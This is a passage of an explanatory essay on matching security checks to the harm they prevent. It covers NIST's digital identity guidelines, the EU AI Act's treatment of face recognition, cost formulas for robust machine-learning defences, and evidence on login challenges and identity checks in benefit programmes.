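In this example, the CAPTCHA refusal prevents about twice as many harmful acts for each legitimate use it blocks. But the face refusal is still better if harassing a stranger does more than twice as much harm as opening a fake account. Harassment usually does far more harm, because the victim may have to move house, while a website can delete a fake account. The two refusals would be closer in value if the CAPTCHA protected a login page and the attacker already had stolen passwords, although such attackers are also the most likely to pay for a solver instead.

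The comparison is different for public figures. Few requests to name a famous person are harmful, and any search engine can find the name in a caption, so b and q are both small while g is large. A company could name public figures and refuse to identify private people, but it would then have to decide who counts as public. A local councillor, a crime victim in the news and a teenager with a popular video are hard cases. Anthropic's blanket rule avoids these decisions but also blocks harmless requests.

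Asking the user to confirm before an agent solves a CAPTCHA blocks fewer legitimate uses than refusing would. If each confirmation takes five seconds, it barely delays someone who wants to book one table, but a spammer opening 100,000 accounts would spend about 139 hours clicking. This works only where OpenAI controls the agent, as it does in ChatGPT. Developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's models have to add the confirmation step themselves, and a spammer would leave it out.

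## Rules that match a check to the harm of its failure: NIST and the EU AI Act

An organisation that knows how much harm a failed check could do still has to decide which documents, devices and thresholds to require. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), whose main volume is SP 800-63-4, set out a method for this. US federal agencies must follow it for their online services, and other organisations may choose to. The European Union's AI Act is a general law that sorts AI systems by their use.

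### How NIST's method works

The method has five steps.

1. Describe the service, including what each group of users can do there and whom a failure could hurt. This includes people who never use the service.

2. For each group of users, rate the harm an impostor could do by getting in as one of them. The organisation considers at least five kinds of harm: disruption of its work, damage to reputation, exposure of information, financial loss, and danger to health, safety or the environment. It rates each as Low (limited), Moderate (serious) or High (severe or catastrophic), or as none.

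3. Combine the ratings into one and choose the matching assurance levels, which describe how strong a check is.

4. Adjust the result after examining its effects on privacy, the barriers it creates for users, and whether it stops the attacks the service is likely to face.

5. Keep measuring how the checks perform, and revise them.

NIST uses separate scales for proving identity at enrolment and for logging in later.

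| Combined harm | Enrolment | Login |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Level 1: basic evidence that the identity is real and belongs to the applicant | Level 1: one factor is enough |
| Moderate | Level 2: more evidence and stricter checks | Level 2: two different factors |
| High | Level 3: an on-site session with a trained agent, who collects a biometric such as a face image | Level 3: two factors, including a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device |

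A further scale covers services that let people log in through another organisation.

The organisation decides how to combine its ratings, and its choice can change the result. Suppose it scores Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, and a service has one High rating and four Low ones. Taking the highest rating gives High, but the average is 1.4, which rounds to Low even if the High rating is for a danger to someone's life. NIST allows both methods if the organisation documents its choice and applies it consistently.

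In step 4, the organisation can raise or lower a level, replace a required control with a comparable one, or add another, but it must record its reasons. NIST does not say how many users it is acceptable to exclude to prevent one fraud, so an organisation needs something like an explicit cost model to decide. Some of the numbers can come from step 5, where NIST recommends tracking how many people fail the check, how many give up, how long it takes and how much fraud gets through.

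### NIST's rules for faces

The volume on logging in, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), allows only limited use of biometrics, partly because a false match rate does not account for active impersonation and partly because faces are not secret. A face therefore counts only when combined with a physical authenticator, such as a phone that holds a secret key, and the organisation must always offer a non-biometric alternative.

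NIST's volume on enrolment has its own rules for comparing a new user's face with an identity document.

| | Enrolment | Login |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 10,000 or better | 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group |
| False non-match rate | Must be 1 in 100 or better | Should be under 5% |
| Presentation attacks | Must detect them, and accept fewer than 7% in tests | Must detect them, and should accept fewer than 7% in tests |
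| Injection attacks | Must look for signs of a false camera and analyse the media for forgery | Should check that the camera and device are genuine |
| People the check would exclude | Should offer help from a trusted referee | Must offer a non-biometric alternative |

Kim and colleagues' reconstructed faces often passed at a false match rate of one in a million, and the required rate is a hundred times looser. The requirement would not stop that attack, so the physical authenticator has to provide most of the protection.

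Attempt limits also provide some protection. After ten failed face logins in a row, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 100 it must turn face login off. These limits drop to five and 50 for a system that does not meet the rules on presentation attacks. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 1% chance of a match (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰).

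Someone with a good mask could succeed much more often. If a system accepts 7% of presentation attacks, just above the permitted maximum, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Repeated attempts with the same mask are not independent, so the real figure could be quite different. But a face check that meets NIST's target is clearly not safe to use alone.

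The rules on injection are stricter at enrolment, probably because a new user has no registered device yet. Someone who injects a video at login still needs the victim's phone or key. At enrolment, a fraudster could register their own phone in the victim's name if the document and face pass the checks. NIST also requires the organisation to notify the person at a confirmed address or phone number after enrolment and explain how to dispute the enrolment. A victim might then learn of a false account within days, rather than when a tax demand arrives.

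A buyer can't easily test these things, but certification may help. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has released criteria for the new guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Biometric Update also reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, has brought its face verification tests closer to NIST's rules by requiring more test subjects at one level and lowering the limits on both kinds of error.

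### Two worked examples

The illustrative ratings here are for a newspaper's comment form protected by a CAPTCHA and a hospital portal that patients log in to using facial recognition. Each column's combined rating is the highest rating in that column.

| Harm if the wrong party gets in | As a commenter | As a moderator | As a patient | As a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Low | Moderate | Low | High |
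| Reputation | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Exposure of information | None | Low | Moderate | High |
| Financial loss | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Health and safety | None | None | Low | High |
| **Combined** | **Low** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **High** |

The commenter column does not fit the method perfectly. Anyone may post, so the threat is a program that posts spam rather than an impostor. The form needs no personal information and has no accounts, so the newspaper does not need identity proofing or a login, despite the Low rating. GSA's *Digital Identity Risk Assessment Playbook* (2026), which helps federal agencies apply the method, likewise assigns no identity level to a service that does not need to know who its users are.

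The newspaper therefore can't use the assurance levels to decide whether it needs a CAPTCHA. Temoshok and colleagues mention CAPTCHAs only as an optional way to stop attackers from locking people out of their accounts with repeated failed logins. But the questions in step 4 still apply. A picture puzzle would take readers' time and exclude some blind people, while a spam filter might prevent much of the same harm. The newspaper could start with the filter and show a puzzle only when a burst of posts looks automated.

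Rating each group separately also shows that moderators' accounts carry a greater risk, because someone who gets into one could delete every comment on the site. The newspaper should therefore require two-factor authentication for moderators before it makes the puzzle harder for everyone else.

For patients, a Moderate rating leads to level 2 for both enrolment and login. At login, the patient's phone compares the face with a template it has stored. If they match, the phone uses its secret key to sign a random message from the portal, and the portal checks the signature. The portal never receives the face, so someone who has a deepfake of the patient but not the phone has nowhere to submit it. Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparing faces on the user's device partly because a central system could expose many people to the same attack.

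Doctors can open many patients' records and change prescriptions, so they need level 3. If patients could also change their recorded allergies, the rating for patients might rise to High, which would require every new patient to enrol in person. The hospital could avoid this by having a nurse confirm each change before it takes effect.

Enrolment could exclude many genuine patients. NIST lets automated document checks reject up to 10% of genuine documents, and face comparison reject up to 1% of genuine pairs. If 100,000 patients tried to enrol and the errors were independent, a system at both limits would reject about 10,900 on the first try (1 − 0.9 × 0.99). Most of these failures would come from the document check. Some people would pass on a second try, but others have no suitable document or cannot use the camera. A trusted referee, such as a trained hospital employee, could help them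 enrol. NIST recommends referees but does not require them.

Step 4 should also cover attackers at home. NIST warns that family members may be a particular threat to some benefits programmes, and the same may be true of health records. Temoshok and colleagues require the face check to be separate from unlocking the phone, so a partner who picks up an unlocked phone cannot simply open the records. But the non-biometric alternative may be a code the partner knows. The hospital could notify the patient of each login and let them hide sensitive records from the portal, while keeping the alternative for people who need it.

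### How the AI Act sorts uses

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk. Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, employment and law enforcement. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet extra requirements.

One of these is Article 15, which requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the defences must address, where appropriate, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. This definition is nearly as broad as Gilmer and colleagues' and would cover both patterned glasses and a deepfake that deceives a liveness model.

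A developer can test a face login against NIST's 7% limit, but Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks. It requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions, but does not explicitly require them to state its accuracy under attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the technical standards that will fill in the detail.

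Annex III, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*, lists "remote biometric identification systems" as high-risk. It excludes verification whose "sole purpose" is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Identification is remote if the person does not actively take part, such as when a ceiling camera films a crowd.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place an airport gate outside the high-risk category if it only compares a traveller with their passport photograph. If the gate also compares the traveller with a criminal database, it becomes remote identification. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. This is sensible, because reviewers in the American wrongful arrests often repeated the software's mistake.

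The draft's examples are not entirely consistent. A camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned visitors is not high-risk, because visitors deliberately step in front of it. But a traveller also steps in front of the airport gate. The difference may be that the traveller knowingly takes part in the passport check but not in the database search.

### Limits on police searches

The Act forbids police to use live remote identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The Act classifies systems used under these exceptions as high-risk.

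The rules for recorded pictures are looser. Under Article 26(10), police who use face recognition to look for a particular suspect must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours from a court, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. The Commission's draft gives the example of comparing a burglar's face from security video with pictures collected at other crime scenes.

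The Detroit search that led to Robert Williams would probably count as initial identification too. In Europe, the software would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but the police would not need a judge's permission to run the search. Article 26(10) forbids police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. This rule resembles part of Detroit's settlement but is less specific. Police might argue that a lineup counts as additional evidence, even when the witness merely repeats the software's comparison. EU countries can pass stricter laws.

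### Why a bank's face login may escape

The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists logging in to a bank account as an example of a use that is not high-risk. A face check that only confirms a customer's identity therefore does not have to meet Article 15, even if an attacker who defeats it could empty the account. Comparing a selfie with an identity document at sign-up appears to be exempt for the same reason.

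The Commission's draft extends the exclusion beyond one-to-one checks to a power plant door that compares each arrival with everyone allowed to enter, because employees actively present themselves. MasterFaces threaten this kind of door most, because a match with any one employee opens it.

These exclusions exist because the Act and NIST's method address different harms. The Commission cites the Act's reasoning that verification is likely to have only a minor effect on people's fundamental rights, compared with systems that can watch many people without their involvement. This is a reasonable judgement about surveillance, but it largely leaves out the harm done when an impostor gets in, which is the starting point of NIST's method.

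Other EU laws may fill part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, and gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people. The second Payment Services Directive generally requires two independent authentication factors when a customer logs in to a payment account online or makes an electronic payment. Its technical rules also require biometric readers to have a very low probability of accepting the wrong person. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to manage and test the security of their computer systems.

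Those payment rules mainly protect existing accounts. When a fraudster opens a new one, anti-money-laundering law is more relevant because it requires banks to verify their customers' identities. None of these laws mentions adversarial examples, but a regulator could find that a bank that ignored injected video had failed to secure its service. For banks, the gap in the AI Act may therefore matter less than it first appears. A gym or dating app that verifies faces has data protection duties too, but usually no banking regulator.

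| Use | NIST's guidelines | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA on a comment form | No assurance level needed | Not listed as high-risk |
| Face login at a bank | Face plus a physical authenticator, if the bank adopts the guidelines | Not high-risk |
| Face check at an office door | Outside the login rules, which cover access over a network | Not high-risk |
| Police search using a still from a video | Outside the guidelines | High-risk |
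| Live police search in a public place | Outside the guidelines | Banned, with exceptions that are high-risk |

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include remote identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that already have their own EU safety rules.

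*Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* notes that the Omnibus did not suspend rules already in force. The ban on live police identification has applied since February 2025, but providers of the software police use for permitted searches have until December 2027 before Article 15 requires resilience to adversarial examples.

### Should the law follow the use?

A rule based on use can treat the same model differently where its errors do different harm. A company might sell one face recogniser for both unlocking phones and searching a police database. A single legal standard for the model would either burden the phone maker with police requirements or give suspects only the protection appropriate to a phone. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* takes a similar approach within the high-risk rules, proposing criteria for adjusting controls such as human oversight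 and cybersecurity to different risk scenarios.

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider defines before selling it, but the use can change after deployment. An office might install cameras to let employees in, then start using them to track people through the building. The airport gate becomes a remote identification system once someone connects it to a criminal database, which may take only a software change.

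The Act partly protects against this. The Commission's draft treats connected components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a police search into harmless-looking parts. Under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But the customer may be unable to fulfil them. For example, an employer that uses Rekognition cannot retrain Amazon's model. The authorities also have to find out about the change, and the employer has little reason to tell them.

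NIST's method relies on the organisation to repeat its assessment when a service gains new functions or faces new threats. This could catch a change that does not alter the legal category. If the hospital later let patients order strong painkillers through the portal, it would still be verifying one face against one template, so its biometric category under the AI Act would stay the same. Under NIST's method, the hospital would have to reassess the danger to health and might need a stronger check.

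## Calculating when a restrictive countermeasure is worth its cost

NIST's method leaves each organisation to decide how many genuine users it may turn away to stop one impostor. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives a formula that helps with this decision. It starts from risk exposure, the probability of an attack multiplied by the cost if it succeeds, and compares an ordinary machine-learning model with a robust one. A robust model is trained to resist adversarial examples, but it usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The same formula works for any defence that causes extra errors.

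### The break-even loss of accuracy

The calculation uses five quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the ordinary model.
- p is the share of all decisions that involve an attack.
- z is the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error, such as turning away a genuine customer.
- c_a is the cost of a successful attack.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Attacks on the robust model give the attacker no advantage, so it errs on them only as often as on anything else, at a rate of 1 − A + z. The average costs per decision are:

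Ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

Robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

Setting these equal and cancelling the errors that both models make leaves:

c_a p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z

The left side is the damage that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the cost of its extra mistakes. If r = c_a/c_n, the two sides balance when the loss of accuracy is:

z* = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

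A robust model that loses less accuracy than z* is worth using, before counting what it costs to build.

The table shows three examples with A = 95%. The first comes from Raff and colleagues, and the other two are illustrative. On the comment form, blocking a genuine comment costs 20 cents and letting spam through costs 2 cents. At the bank, turning away a genuine applicant costs $10 and opening a false account costs $10,000.

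| | Equal costs | Bot check on a comment form | Bank's face check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio r | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Attack share p | 1% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Break-even loss z* | 0.95 points | about 3.9 points | about 47.5 points |
| Lowest acceptable accuracy | 94.05% | about 91.1% | about 47.5% |

Attacks are 300 times as common on the comment form as at the bank, but the bank can accept a loss of accuracy 12 times as large. When attacks are a small share of decisions, the acceptable loss depends mainly on the product of frequency and cost, rp, which is 0.03 for the comment form and 1 for the bank. Someone who considered only frequency would protect the comment form first, while considering only cost might lead to heavy spending on an attack that almost never happens.

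The arithmetic behind the bank's result is right, even though the result looks absurd. In a million applications, 1,000 attacks would cost $10 million and ordinary errors about $0.5 million. A defence that raised the error rate to 52.5% would cost about $5.25 million in honest applicants turned away and $5.25 million in attacks that still got through, so the total would be the same $10.5 million. z* is therefore the most that the bank should give up, and it would look for a cheaper defence long before it rejected half its customers.

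### Adding the cost of building the defence

Let D be the cost of building the defence, divided by the number of decisions it will make. If c_n = c_a, the robust model breaks even when each error costs:

D / (Ap − z)

The paper's equation has a minus sign before the cost of attacks on the robust model, but this result requires a plus sign.

Suppose a defence costs $200,000, lowers accuracy by 0.45 percentage points (z = 0.0045) and is used for 10 million decisions, so D, the cost per decision, is 2 cents. With A = 0.95 and p = 0.01, Ap − z is 0.005, and the defence is worth its cost if an error costs more than $4. For a small company that makes 100,000 decisions, D is $2 and an error would have to cost more than $400. If z reaches 0.95 points, the defence is not worth its cost however expensive an error is, because it causes as many errors as it prevents.

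### What robust models lose in practice

Measured losses are much larger than 0.95 points. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 186 robust image classifiers and compared nearly all of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The mean loss on four benchmarks ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, or from 4 to 14 points when Bunzel included only exact design matches.

Robust models also fail to stop every attack. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, classified 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 75.28% of attacked ones. A more general formula can include this. If a share s₀ of attacks succeeds without the defence and a share s₁ succeeds with it, the break-even loss is:

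z* = rp(s₀ − s₁) / (1 − p)

With equal costs, p = 1%, s₀ = 1 and s₁ = 0.247, the acceptable loss falls from 0.95 to 0.76 points. It falls further if attackers often fail even without the defence. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. Against such attackers, even a perfect defence would justify losing at most 0.33 points.

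*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) does a similar calculation with published results for a well-known robust classifier. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the undefended version. If all errors are equally bad, the robust version was better only when more than about 17% of the pictures were adversarial.

The bank in the example could absorb any of these losses. But a large z* justifies an expensive defence only if that defence stops the attacks the bank faces, and robust training does not stop injected video.

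### Changing what surrounds the model

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model, because changing the system around the model often reduces the risk at a lower cost. They reviewed eight reported attacks and suggested remedies. For the Shanghai tax fraud, they recommend registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key. A company could counter a sound that fools a voice login by accepting calls only from registered phones. A printed patch on a hat may confuse a face recogniser, but a person looking at the picture would notice it.

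Raff and colleagues found one case where they saw few alternatives to robust machine learning. Researchers had studied an antivirus product on their own computers and discovered text that made it accept malicious files. The company could not hide the product from attackers because it sold the product to the public. Raff and colleagues also advise banks and governments to treat robustness as a priority, since their attackers have more to gain or more resources. Raff and colleagues based these recommendations on their judgement of each case, and did not measure how often attacks occur or how well their remedies work.

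Such remedies can burden users too. The table compares four of them.

| Countermeasure | Protection | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Good against repeated guessing, poor against an attacker who is likely to succeed at once | Slight for most people, heavy for those whom the check often rejects |
| Second factors | Good against a stolen face or password, weaker if the attacker can trick the victim | Falls on people who have lost their phone or do not own one |
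| In-person enrolment | Prevents injected video and exposes the attacker to arrest | Travel and waiting, worst for disabled people and those far from an office |
| Human audit | Reveals how common attacks are and catches some of them | Mostly staff time, unless users have to wait for the result |

The value of a rate limit depends on the attacker's chance of success on each attempt. If that chance is 1%, allowing five attempts instead of 100 cuts the overall chance from 63% to 5%. An attacker who succeeds on half of attempts would still get in 97% of the time with five attempts. A limit on each account does nothing against someone who tries each of 10,000 accounts once. Most honest users will never reach the limit, but a person whose face the system recognizes poorly may reach it every time.

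*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measures second factors on real Google accounts, using data from over 350,000 hijacking attempts and 1.2 million challenges shown to legitimate users. The table shows four of the challenges. Phishing attacks use details that victims have typed into a fake page, and targeted attacks aim at a chosen person.

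| Challenge | Phishing attacks stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Legitimate users who passed, on a new device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the last login location | 10% | no figure | 77% |
| Give the account's phone number | 26% | 50% | 65% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 96% | 76% | 62% |
| Approve a prompt on a phone | 99% | 90% | 38% |

Fewer legitimate users passed the stronger challenges. The 50% figure is uncertain by about 20 points because the sample was small, and the users on new devices may have included a few hijackers. Most failures were temporary, and over 97% of users got into their accounts soon afterwards, so the average failure is closer to losing a few minutes than to losing an account. The data come from 2017 and 2018, so they are a better guide to the trade-off than to what current attackers can do.

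In-person enrolment, which NIST requires at its highest level, forces an attacker to appear at a counter with a forged document. It is the most burdensome of the four for honest people, and it gives little protection if an impostor can later replace the key or phone through a weaker online process.

A random audit can estimate the missing value, p. If auditors examine 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%. If they can recognise only half the attacks, that upper limit doubles to 0.2%. This would be more than enough for the comment form. For the bank, where r is 1,000, an attack share of 0.1% still justifies losing 47.5 points. To show that z* was below one point, the bank would have to audit about 280,000 decisions without finding an attack. Random audits therefore work best where attacks are common, and a bank learns more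 from investigating suspicious accounts.

### Checking everyone or only suspicious cases

Google (2019) explained that it does not challenge every login because challenges add friction and can lock people out. In an experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when challenged.

By this formula, a challenge can turn away a much larger share of the legitimate users who face it and still be worth using if the website challenges only suspicious logins. Suppose that 1,000 of a million logins are attacks, a successful attack costs ten times as much as turning away a legitimate user, and a challenge stops 96% of attacks. If the website challenges everyone, the challenge is worth using only if it turns away less than about 1% of legitimate users. If the website instead challenges only the 2% of logins that look most suspicious, and these include 900 of the attacks, then attacks make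 up 4.5% of the group. The challenge would then be worth using even if it turned away 45% of the legitimate users in that group. However, the other 100 attacks would go unchallenged.

The US Social Security Administration tried a broader check in April 2025, placing a three-day hold on benefit claims made by phone while software checked them for fraud. According to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025), the software found two probable frauds in over 110,000 claims, and the check slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. If both frauds were real and every claim was delayed, the check was worthwhile only if preventing one fraud was worth at least 55,000 times the harm of delaying one claim, or $55,000 if each delay did $1 of harm.

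Leland Dudek, a senior adviser at the agency, replied that it had stopped 20,000 fraud attempts in 30 days. That figure covered all transactions involving direct deposit, both by phone and online, so it is weak evidence about phone claims. According to a spokesperson quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), the agency was refining the software to flag only the most likely frauds.

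### Attackers respond to the prize

The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers choose targets partly by what they can gain. Samsinger and colleagues model this choice. If an attempt costs O, a failure costs the attacker a further F, and a success brings a gain G, attacking pays when the chance of success is above:

(O + F) / (G + F)

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and the prize is $1,000. If failure has no penalty, the attack pays whenever it succeeds more than 0.1% of the time. A defence that cuts the success rate from 50% to 5% reduces the damage but does not stop the attacker. If each failure costs the attacker $100, perhaps because the bank blocks a phone linked to the fraud, the attack pays only when it succeeds more than about 9% of the time, so the same defence now deters the attacker. Samsinger and colleagues think that penalties are usually negligible, so a rational attacker will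 attack whenever there is a slight chance of success.

A developer should therefore estimate p twice, once with the defence and once without it. Call these p₁ and p₀. The break-even loss becomes:

z* = [(1 − p₀)(1 − A) + rp₀] / (1 − p₁ + rp₁) − (1 − A)

Suppose A is 0.95, r is 10, and attacks are 0.1% of decisions with the defence but would rise to 2% without it. The developer can accept a loss of 19.7 points. Using the 0.1% figure for both cases would give only 0.9 points, and the developer might remove a defence that was keeping attacks rare. The Social Security figures have the same weakness, since some fraudsters may have stopped phoning once they heard about the check. But the agency would need evidence of this, because otherwise it could defend any useless check by saying that it deters people.

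### Rare losses and linked failures

An average cost estimated from past attacks can be far too low if rare attacks cause most of the losses. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 successful attacks cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $1,100. A company that studied 500 past attacks would have a 61% chance of seeing none of the large ones, and would then estimate c_a at $100, about one-eleventh of the true average.

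The company should include plausible extreme cases in its estimate of c_a, even if it has never seen one. It should also ask whether it or the victim could survive the worst loss, because risk exposure is the same for one loss of $1 million as for 10,000 losses of $100. A limit on transfers from new accounts helps with both problems. If the limit kept the largest loss to $5,000, the average loss would fall to about $105, and only customers who needed to make a large transfer early would notice the limit.

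One failure can also lead to others. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2026), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, describes Login.gov, a service that lets people use one account at many federal agencies. In May 2025 the service's managers reported that fraudulent accounts had passed its identity check. For a shared check, c_a has to include the harm an impostor could do at every agency that accepts the account. For example, if a false bank account costs $300 directly, has a 20% chance of helping someone steal $5,000, and has a 5% chance of leading to a fraudulent loan of $10,000, c_a is $1,800 instead of $300.

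A second factor also adds less protection when attackers who pass the first check are more likely to pass the second. If an attacker passes a face check 10% of the time and an email check 8% of the time, they would pass both 0.8% of the time, provided the two are independent. But someone who has stolen enough to imitate a victim may also have the victim's email password. If half of those who pass the face check can also read the email, 5% pass both. The developer therefore needs to know how often attackers who pass the first check also pass the second. In a study by Doerfler and colleagues, phishers passed 8% of the challenges that sent a code to a backup email address, probably in part because some already controlled that account.

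### Costs that fall on other people

A developer may count a rejected user only as a lost sale or a support call, but the user may have lost a day's work or a benefit payment. If the bank in the earlier example had included $40 of harm to each rejected applicant, c_n would be $50 and r would be 200. The break-even loss would fall from 47.5 to about 15.8 points. The bank should also count harm to victims, which would raise r. GAO lists lost time and emotional distress among the effects of identity theft.

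The uncounted harm to legitimate users can be large. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) examines stricter biometric identity requirements in India's largest social protection programme. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

The Social Security Administration has estimated the value of the time people spend changing their bank details by phone. They must now generate a code through an online account to do this. The agency considers the change high-risk because a thief could redirect someone's payments. The agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that about 2.08 million of 2.64 million people a year will drop out and use another method, such as visiting an office or asking their bank. It values the time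 that all 2.64 million spend on the change at $28.5 million.

That estimate includes waiting but not travel. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, an American research institute that opposes the policy, says people will spend an extra million hours travelling to offices, while the policy saves $2 million a year. At the agency's value of $23.47 an hour, the travel alone would cost over ten times the saving.

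Users may also avoid a check that takes too much effort. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) argues that ignoring security advice is often rational, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents. If customers respond to a difficult login by sharing a code with a relative or choosing the weakest alternative, s₁ rises and the defence is worth less than tests suggested.

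An average rejection rate can hide who is excluded. A check that turns away 3% of users at random, most of whom pass on a second try, does less harm than one that permanently shuts out the 3% who cannot see the screen. The developer should calculate z and c_n separately for each group and give people the check would exclude another way in. The Social Security Administration allows staff to waive the code for people in dire need, who answer questions about themselves instead. It admits that these questions are less effective against fraud, so it has to estimate p separately for this route. Attackers may choose the route because it is easier.
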